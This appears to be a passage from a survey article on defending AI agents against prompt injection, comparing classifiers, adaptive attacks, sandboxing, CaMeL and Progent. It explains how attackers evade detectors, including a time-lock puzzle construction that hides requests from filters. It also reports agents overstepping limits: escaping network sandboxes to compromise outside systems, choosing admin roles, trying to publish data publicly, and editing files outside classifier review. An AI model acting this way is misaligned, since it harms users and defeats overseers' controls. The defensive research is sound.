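*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates test results. Fomin gathered 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract a hidden password, and injections in emails and tool results. Fomin trained probes on a language model's activations and tested them in two ways.

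The usual way to test a classifier is five-fold cross-validation. Fomin divided the texts at random into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Fomin also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, training on all the datasets except one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. A randomly chosen harmless text therefore outscored a randomly chosen attack 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. With three other models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The table shows accuracy on the six datasets with their own test sets.

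| Dataset | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns come from different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The Enron row matters most for an email agent. Enron is a collection of ordinary, harmless office emails, and a probe trained without any Enron data flagged 17.4% of them.

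It is hard to predict which unfamiliar sources a classifier will perform poorly on. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark without training on it, while the same kind of probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

One likely cause is that classifiers learn to recognize datasets as well as attacks. Most of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can often get the right answer by recognizing which dataset a text came from. A separate classifier named the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. But recognizing datasets doesn't fully explain the gap. Fomin identified 14 apparent shortcuts among one classifier's 50 most influential features, and removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem changed accuracy by between −1.75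 and +0.7 points.

The 0.912 may also slightly understate the classifiers' performance. It pools scores from separately trained classifiers whose best thresholds varied widely, so some of the drop could come from mismatched scales. Varying thresholds are still a problem for a developer, who has to choose one before seeing the new text.

Ready-made detectors did no better on these datasets. Prompt Guard 2 detected 37.3% of the indirect injections with a false positive rate of 0.4%, Llama Guard detected 27.4% with a false positive rate of 3.0%, and ProtectAI's second model detected about 8% with a false positive rate of 4.2%. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of all the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts.

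### Web pages as a browsing agent reads them

A browsing agent usually reads a page as a long machine-written list of its text, links and buttons, which looks very different from the prompts in most training sets. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built MUZZLE, a tool that generates injections against browsing agents, and ran it on a set of simulated websites. In an appendix to their paper, *MUZZLE*, they tested nine detectors on page listings of this kind.

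The researchers took 109 clean page descriptions from the agents' records and 31 that contained a placeholder where an attack could go. They filled the placeholders with injections from a pool of 79 that had at least partly succeeded, producing 817 page descriptions with an injection. They also gave the detectors the injections alone.

| Detector | Pages with an injection flagged | Injections alone flagged | Clean pages flagged |
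|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 22.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.8% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.3% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 89.5% | 55.7% | 98.2% |

Every detector with a tolerable false positive rate missed more than two thirds of the injections. Prompt Guard 2 flagged pages with an injection about as often as clean ones. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged clean pages more often than pages with an injection, an extreme case of the over-defense that Li and Liu measured. Developers had reported near-perfect results for all nine detectors in their own tests, according to Syros and colleagues.

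Llama Guard 4 flagged 59.5% of the injections when given them alone but only 14.3% of the web pages that contained one, probably because an injection is only a few sentences in a long page. The encoders avoided this problem by scoring each page in segments.

DataSentinel's results are stranger, since it flagged the pages far more often than the injections in them. It may have been reacting to something else about those 31 pages. The 817 test items are all variations on those pages, so they are much weaker evidence than 817 unrelated pages. Llama Guard was also used outside its purpose, which is to detect harmful subject matter.

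None of these detectors was running when MUZZLE generated its injections, so the attacks could not be adapted to them. The detectors therefore missed injections mostly because the material was unfamiliar.

Developers can respond by training on the material their own product handles, which seems to have helped the Horizon-Labs detector in Liu's test. A company that runs an email agent has plenty of harmless email to train on and should be able to reduce false alarms, but it has far fewer examples of the attacks it will face next year. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can show before release how much worse a classifier does on unfamiliar data, though Fomin warns that it will understate the drop if all the datasets were built in similar ways. Classifiers trained on the same public collections probably also share blind spots, which would be one source of the correlated misses that weaken a second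 layer.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

A static benchmark can't show what happens after an attack fails and its author tries something else. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated that process for the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks. AutoDojo starts from published injections and records how often each one works against a defended agent. It then repeats the following steps six times:

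1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, reads the list of injections and their scores and proposes reasons why some did better than others.
2. It writes one new injection based on that diagnosis.
3. AutoDojo puts the new injection into content that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and runs the agent on several different user requests that lead it there.
4. The number of successes becomes the new injection's score, and both go on the list.

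The score is *S*(*x*) = Σ **1**[the agent carries out the attacker's task for request *c* when it reads *x*], summed over all user requests *c*. Using several requests is realistic because an attacker who posts a review can't know who will ask an agent about the hotel. The attacking model has general information about the kinds of defense that exist, but not about which one is running, and it can't inspect the agent.

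Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the input classifiers did much worse once the attacks could adapt.

| Defense | Attack success, static attack | Attack success, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected text. PIGuard blocked every static attack, so it would have looked perfect on that benchmark alone. It still helped against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense. But PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector also removed harmless content that the agent needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

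The underlying model made at least as much difference as the classifier. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks both evaded PIGuard and succeeded only 4.6% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without any defense, so any classifier paired with it would look excellent on a static test.

An adaptive test also reveals only the weaknesses its particular attacker could find. AutoDojo succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, while the best of four earlier attack tools, given the same number of runs, succeeded 18.1% of the time. A stronger attacker might well do better than AutoDojo. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave their attackers far more computing power and broke 12 published defenses, most with success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

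### Do real attackers get to practice?

Defenders can object that few real attackers have these advantages. Someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know which agent will read it, which classifier protects that agent or what the agent's user wants. The attacker may never find out whether the attack worked, and failed attempts can alert the defender.

This is a fair objection to tests that allow hundreds of attempts at one known task, such as the stronger version of Shade. It applies less to AutoDojo, which needed only six rounds and did not have to identify the defense. Some attackers also get good feedback. Ma and colleagues point out that someone who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive.

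An attacker can also test attacks in private. PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 are free to download, and anyone can pay for a commercial agent and test attacks on their own account. The objection is therefore strongest when only the developer can access the classifier and the product around it detects repeated failures and cuts off the accounts behind them. Even then, the attacker can develop the injection on a similar agent and hope it also works on the target.

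### Requests that leave the decision to strangers

AutoDojo also showed that the wording of a user's request affects how well a classifier protects the user. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some specify everything, such as a request to change an address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. The vaguest leave the action open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

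With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the static attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests that left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds of request. PIGuard, ProtectAI's detector and DataFilter seemed to narrow this gap on the static test, but adaptive attacks widened it again. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded 54.2% of the time on open-ended requests and 17.3% on fully specified ones.

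The percentages for open-ended requests are all close to multiples of 1/24, which suggests that they come from only about 24 cases. The direction of the difference is still believable, because it held with and without a defense and on more than one model. A user who asks an agent to do everything on a list has told it to take instructions from whoever wrote the list. A classifier that removes instructions from that list will therefore either break the task or let some attacks through.

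Users can protect themselves a little by being specific, but people use agents partly to avoid spelling out every step.

### Facts the classifier doesn't have

Even a precise request may not give a classifier enough information to judge it. Suppose a traveler asks an agent to deal with the day's messages, and one of them asks for a scan of the traveler's passport to complete a hotel check-in. This is routine if the traveler has a room booked there, and probably identity theft if not. The email's text could be the same in both cases, so training on emails alone would not teach a classifier to tell them apart. It would have to look up the booking and check whether the message really came from the hotel.

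A classifier without such context can only flag more or less of everything. Fomin tested a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B with four differently worded sets of instructions, and the share of indirect injections it detected ranged from 11% to 93%. With the wording that produced 93%, the judge also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. It flagged 40.6% of the ordinary questions in another, so missing context wasn't its only problem.

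Harm can also build up over several steps that each look reasonable. An agent preparing documents for a client might copy a folder to shared storage, change the sharing setting so that a link works, and post the link in a project forum. Each step is routine, so a classifier that judges each call separately has nothing to flag. Together, the steps publish the folder, which could be disastrous depending on what is in it and who reads the forum.

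Software installation gives attackers many such opportunities, because a coding agent is supposed to follow a package's directions. Willison (2026) suggested a malicious package as a possible attack on auto mode and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's result that none of 720 attempts succeeded. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed.

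The usual response is to give the classifier more information. A classifier that receives the whole session can connect the copied folder with the public link, and auto mode's classifier does receive all the earlier tool calls. But it must allow or block each call before the next one is made, so the earlier steps have already taken effect by the time the pattern is clear. More information also doesn't guarantee better decisions, as Anthropic found when it gave its classifier the agent's prose and the tool results.

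Prompt injection adds a further problem, because much of the missing information is in content that an attacker can write. The hotel booking might be in the same mailbox as the suspicious email, and an attacker who can send one message can also send a false booking confirmation. A developer can reduce this risk by taking facts from sources that outsiders can't edit, such as the user's payment records, but many tasks have no such source.

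### Actions that never reach the classifier

Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without the classifier checking the edits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined effect of this exemption and the classifier's errors. It was the first independent evaluation of auto mode and covered the system as of April 2026.

The test used 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. The user gave permission to act only on items with the right ticket number, owner and environment, which appeared alongside very similar items belonging to other people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers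 and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labeled each action by comparing it with the list of permitted items, and a human reviewer agreed with the labels in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
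| The 93 file edits that didn't | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

More than a third of the actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent edited the file that recorded the system's state instead, without trying to evade the classifier. In the task of deleting stored files, 49 of the 78 unsafe actions that got through were such edits.

That task dominates the total, but the miss rate without it would be 37 out of 58, or about 64%, which is still far above the 17% that Anthropic measured. The set-up also made the gap larger than it would be in most projects. In these containers, changing a line in a project file stood for canceling a job or deleting stored data. In an ordinary project, an edit usually has no outside effect until somebody runs or deploys the code. The tests are more realistic for teams that keep their server configuration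 in project files and apply changes automatically.

### Why the miss rate is so much higher than Anthropic's

Anthropic measured its 17% rate on actions that its employees had noticed were excessive, so many of them were probably conspicuous. Ji and colleagues built cases near the limit of what the user had allowed, where the right target and the wrong one might differ by a few characters. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable, and they present the difference as evidence of how much the workload affects the rate.

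Vague wording can't be the main explanation, though. The system missed 80.8% of unsafe actions when requests were most explicit, 87.8% when they were vaguest, and 72.7%, the lowest rate, at a level in between. The scope of the action seems to have mattered more. The system missed 94.4% when the request concerned a single named item and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although differences between the four tasks explain part of that trend.

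Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats bulk operations as risky without checking whether the user is allowed to act on each item. It can hardly check this, because the tool results show who owns which job, and auto mode hides those results from it. In riskier environments, the classifier blocked both unsafe and safe actions more often. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

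Auto mode helped only slightly overall. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with all permission checks turned off and 32.8% in auto mode. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

None of these tasks involved an attacker, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether similar gaps exist for prompt injection. The exemption for file edits probably helps hijacked agents as well as careless ones, since it applies regardless of why an agent makes an edit. But the 70.3% figure is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a hijacked agent that tries to send passwords to a stranger, which is a much more obvious violation.

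Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the repository, so the April figures may be out of date. It also argues that the fair comparison is with human reviewers, and reports that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, who might also have approved cancelling a job whose name was one digit off.

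Input classifiers also have coverage gaps. Fomin couldn't test Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on attacks that arrive through an agent's tool calls, because neither accepts tool definitions. A developer who connects such a classifier to an agent has to decide which parts of the context to pass to it as plain text, and the classifier doesn't check anything left out.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

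Better data, more context and wider coverage would each reduce some of these failures. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no fast input filter could catch every harmful prompt, whatever data its developers used.

They consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does and runs much faster than the model. This speed gap is realistic, because a developer who had a filter as capable as the model, and trusted it, would have little reason to keep using the untrusted model.

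The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a fixed amount of computation to solve. A standard version multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which is the remainder left after squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and dividing by *n*. Someone who knows *p* and *q* can first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is usually far smaller. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't speed this up.

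For example, with *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the shortcut reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives the same answer. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger *t*.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Harmless prompts vary a great deal. A program that generates them makes many random choices between words.
2. An attacker generates a prompt in the same way but replaces the random choices with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, these look random, so the finished prompt looks like any other harmless one.
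3. The model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

In terms of error rates, the filter must flag these attacks about as often as it flags harmless prompts:

P(flagged | attack) ≈ P(flagged | harmless)

If it flags 0.5% of harmless prompts, it will also catch only about 0.5% of these attacks. Lowering the threshold raises both figures together.

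### How far the proof applies

Step 3 is the weakest step, because no ordinary language model looks for puzzles hidden in its users' choice of words. The theorem shows that a model with this behavior could exist. Ball and colleagues admit that their example is contrived, but they argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many real injections a filter will miss.

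The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues prove versions of the result that hold even for much more powerful filters, but in those the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker uses. Either would be strange in a commercial model unless somebody had tampered with its training.

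The theorem doesn't directly cover probes, because a probe reads the guarded model's activations. If the model has to solve the puzzle before it can obey, its activations probably contain some trace of the decrypted request. The probe could then use the results of computation that it couldn't do itself, though it might not recognize the request.

A small classifier used as an input filter will have trouble with injections that are too hard for it to understand, such as those in a language or format that only the larger model reads well. Developers can test for this gap and narrow it by using a larger classifier, which costs more to run.

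Checks on the model's output are in a better position. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for them, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only where harm is hard to recognize in the output, such as their example of a complex business plan with a subtle recommendation to exclude customers with certain characteristics. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize.

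Harm in an agent's output can be easy or hard to detect. An email that no input classifier could identify as an attack still has to lead to a tool call before it can do much damage, and a fairly simple action classifier can detect that forwarding a mailbox to a stranger is harmful. A call that adds a thousand lines of code to a project is harder to check, because a deliberate flaw in the code may be harder to find than it was to write.

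## Limits on what an agent can do, and whether classifiers are still needed

Every guard classifier must judge whether a text or action looks like part of an attack. Developers can avoid the need for that judgment for some actions by making them impossible. If the email agent has no tool for sending mail, it can't forward the mailbox, however persuasive the vendor inquiry is.

### Fewer tools and fewer destinations

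Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. To draft replies, the email agent needs to read messages and save drafts. The harness can leave out the tools for sending, forwarding and deleting mail, and the user can send the drafts by hand.

This is harder with a coding agent, which often runs commands that could do almost anything. Developers often put such an agent in a sandbox like the one around Codex. They may let it connect only to a few network destinations, such as the company's code repository and a registry of software packages. An injection might still make the agent read a password, but the agent would have few places to send it.

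These limits work only if they cover every route an attacker could use. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) examined eleven attacks on real agents and found that in every case the system let information flow where it shouldn't have. In one, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but exempted a harmless-looking command that could do the same.

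Christodorescu and colleagues also discuss an incident at OpenAI that involved no outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents got around their network restrictions through a shared package service. The sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the service could make outside requests for the agents. The agents went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the containment was incomplete, not that containment is hopeless. That seems right, but OpenAI is an experienced developer, and most companies will find it just as hard to check every shared service.

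### A plan the email can't change

Some agents have to read strangers' text and also act on the user's accounts. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing that work between two models, one that can act but never reads untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts an ordinary program between the two models and attaches labels to the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design in detail. Applied to the email task, it would work like this:

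1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program to fetch the unread messages, pick out the meeting requests, write a reply to each and save the replies as drafts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each message as a variable, with labels for where the message came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs to know what a message contains, the interpreter passes the message to a quarantined model. This model reads the vendor inquiry, hidden instruction included, and returns an answer such as "not a meeting request". The planning model never reads the inquiry.
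4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the call's arguments against a security policy.

The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in an email can add one. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. Here, that might result in a badly worded draft or an overlooked meeting request.

The policy check matters when a plan does send something. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read a value *x*. If the program combines *x* and *y* into *z*, only people who may read both should read the result:

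*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

A simple policy lets the agent send *z* to a recipient only if that recipient is in *R*(*z*). Only the user may read the whole mailbox, so if a plan included a step to forward it to an address found in the vendor's email, the interpreter would refuse the call.

The same check helps with the false new address for the accountant. If the policy names the accountant's old address as a permitted reader of the invoices, the interpreter will refuse to send them to the new one, without determining whether the email about the change is genuine. The user can then confirm or reject the new address.

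But a strict policy also blocks ordinary work. Suppose the user wants the agent to reply to meeting requests, and one reply mentions when the user is free. The sender may read the original request, but only the user may read the calendar, so only the user may read a reply that draws on both. The interpreter would block the reply unless someone wrote an exception that releases free times but not the rest of the calendar.

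### What CaMeL costs

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the models processed nearly three times as much text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from the original paper.

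Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates work to specialized ones. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Giving each agent its own instance of CaMeL, without any data policies, reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then read that text as if it came from the user. When the researchers passed such text through a separate channel that the planning model couldn't read, no attacks succeeded.

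Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

CaMeL reduced task completion much more on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, than it had in the original paper. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before any tool returns results, so a CaMeL agent cannot add a step it turns out to need, as an ordinary agent can. When Ma and colleagues compared ten defenses, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but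 it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defense on four of the five models.

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer screen, because the program has to account for what the screen might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) needed programs with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% with a single attempt. An attacker can also exploit a step already in the program without adding a new one. In their tests, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to an attacker's site, because the program included a branch for dismissing cookie notices. They call this branch steering, and cross-checks by other models didn't reliably stop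 it.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each proposed tool call against a list of rules. A rule can restrict a tool's arguments, for example by allowing chat messages only to the user's own account. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers more information.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list contained in an email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The agent then finds that the list requires posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes allowing three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox. If this instruction fools the rule-writing model, the model will also propose allowing the agent to send email.

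Progent treats both proposals as expansions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and an expansion when it allows any call that *P* didn't. A solver, which is a program for checking logical conditions, determines which it is. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but an expansion needs approval, which can come from a person or from a fixed setting. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

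With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. These tests automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped those as well. The enforcement software worked as intended, so the weak point was the model that wrote the rules.

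### "An authorization problem, not a content problem"

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that prompt injection in an agent with tools "is an authorization problem, not a content problem". The damage comes from an action, such as leaking a record or making a bank transfer, so a defense should check whether the agent was allowed to take that action, whatever text led to it. They point out that developers solved SQL injection with parameterized queries rather than better detectors.

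For agents, they propose a rule from a security model that Kenneth Biba described in 1977. A program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust and may not take actions that require a higher one:

level(action) ≤ lowest level of anything the agent has read

Under this rule, an email agent that has read a stranger's message could still save a draft but would need the user's approval to send it.

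Narisetty and colleagues also criticize the evidence for systems like CaMeL and Progent. Most of it comes from static benchmarks, on which many classifiers also looked strong until attackers adapted. They therefore tested Progent against an injection meant to make the rule-writing model treat the harmful action as a normal part of the task. Both the agent and the rule-writing model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran the whole test three times.

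| Suite | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | User's tasks completed under attack, no defense | User's tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

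Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but that attack was probably weak. It succeeded less often than the standard one, perhaps because the milder wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The workspace suite, which covers email and calendars, is the closest to the email agent's work. No attack in that suite succeeded even without Progent, so the test shows no security benefit for that kind of work, while Progent halved the number of tasks completed. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, though they acknowledge these limits.

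Ma and colleagues provide better evidence. Their AutoDojo attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 28.0% against the input classifier PIGuard. When requests left the action open, attacks got past PIGuard more than half the time but got past Progent at most 11% of the time. Progent often allowed only tools that read data for these requests, so rewording the injection didn't help the attacker. It lowered the completion rate of ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points in these tests, so the heavy losses with Qwen may be partly due to a weak model writing the rules.

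### Where permissions stop helping

A permission system can allow a tool call that serves an attacker if the agent is authorized to use that tool. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a permission system, and other defenses on tasks in which the agent has to use what it reads to decide what to do next. Progent stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent switch to an unauthorized tool. It did little against attacks that changed an argument, such as an account number, or that planted a false fact so that the agent took the wrong branch of a task. With Progent in place, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 41 defenses published up to October 2025 and judged that 34 couldn't handle tasks that depend on what the agent reads at all.

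The authorization argument also doesn't cover harm that needs no unauthorized action. If an injection makes an agent describe a phishing email as legitimate, the agent has only written the summary the user asked for. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say the deepest open problem for their approach is tasks in which untrusted text has to trigger an action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar when someone requests one by email.

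Someone also has to write the policy, which is hard because an agent's job changes with every request. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that simple software can't enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive" for that user and that task. Existing systems usually have a language model translate such rules into formal ones, but nobody has a reliable way to check the translation, so a system may enforce the wrong policy even if its enforcement is perfectly predictable.

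Even a good permission policy may not last, because users turn off prompts that interrupt their work. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As of June 2026, the share of users with a standing rule that allowed shell commands was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A designer who relies on permissions alone has to expect many users to remove them.

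### The dispute over classifiers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all treat classifiers as one layer of defense among several. The best evidence for this comes from tests that run the same attacks with and without classifiers, such as those on Codex and Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic also describes incidents that ordinary permissions could easily have allowed. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The action classifier blocked both. Anthropic selected these successes itself, and the number of failures is unknown, but they show that a classifier can catch an agent misusing tools it needs for its work, even when the mistake is apparent only from the request.

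Narisetty and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They accept that classifiers can reduce incidents but would build security on fixed rules, because a classifier can't guarantee anything against an attacker who adapts. Christodorescu and colleagues agree that security must not depend on a model's judgment, but support using models and fixed rules together. Their best evidence is that some classifiers looked nearly perfect until Nasr and colleagues, or AutoDojo, adapted the attacks. A low attack success rate on a benchmark can also do harm if it persuades a company to give an agent access it would otherwise have withheld. Anthropic, for instance, promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours.

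This is a strong case against relying on input classifiers. The case is weaker against an action classifier that never reads the attacker's text, since most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke worked on the model or the text it reads. The alternative also depends on the kind of judgment that fixed rules were supposed to replace, whenever a language model writes Progent's rules or a tired user approves an expansion of what they allow. Shi and colleagues present Progent as a layer to combine with other defenses. It reduced attack success even for models that already resisted most injections, from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.

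The third position is that models are becoming resistant enough to make classifiers nearly redundant. Few researchers defend it outright, and Christodorescu and colleagues discuss it mainly as an objection to their own view, but the evidence for it has improved over the past year. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without any help, and in the Trajectory Labs test the newest Claude models were almost as safe without auto mode as with it. On results like these, a classifier has almost nothing to stop, and an agent using CaMeL does a good deal less useful work in order to remove a risk of 1.5% or less.

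Those results came from attacks that weren't aimed at the models being tested. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker on the test scenarios, most attempts against the unprotected Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and human attackers have also succeeded against GPT-5.5. Some models also resist injections well in one kind of work and badly in another. A developer who drops the classifier is assuming that future attackers will resemble those in the benchmark.

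The need for a classifier therefore depends on how tightly a developer can restrict the agent. If an email assistant can only save drafts, a classifier protects mainly against misleading text, since the agent can't send anything. A general coding or browsing agent needs so many permissions that fixed rules can't exclude every harmful action, so a classifier is worth having even if it misses several percent of attacks. Adding one doesn't justify loosening the sandbox, because the classifier only makes successful attacks rarer, and the sandbox limits what an attacker can take when one succeeds.

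### What official and industry guidance asks for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is closest to the view that developers should plan for failure. In a post for the agency, David C asks them to limit the damage from attacks as well as make them rarer. Narisetty and colleagues cite a warning from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, that a model used to screen for injections is itself vulnerable to them. They also quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

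Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", because it relies on classification. Organizations can add their own list of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at a user's request, but a language model still has to recognize those actions. To block a command that must never run, an administrator is better off using an ordinary permission rule.
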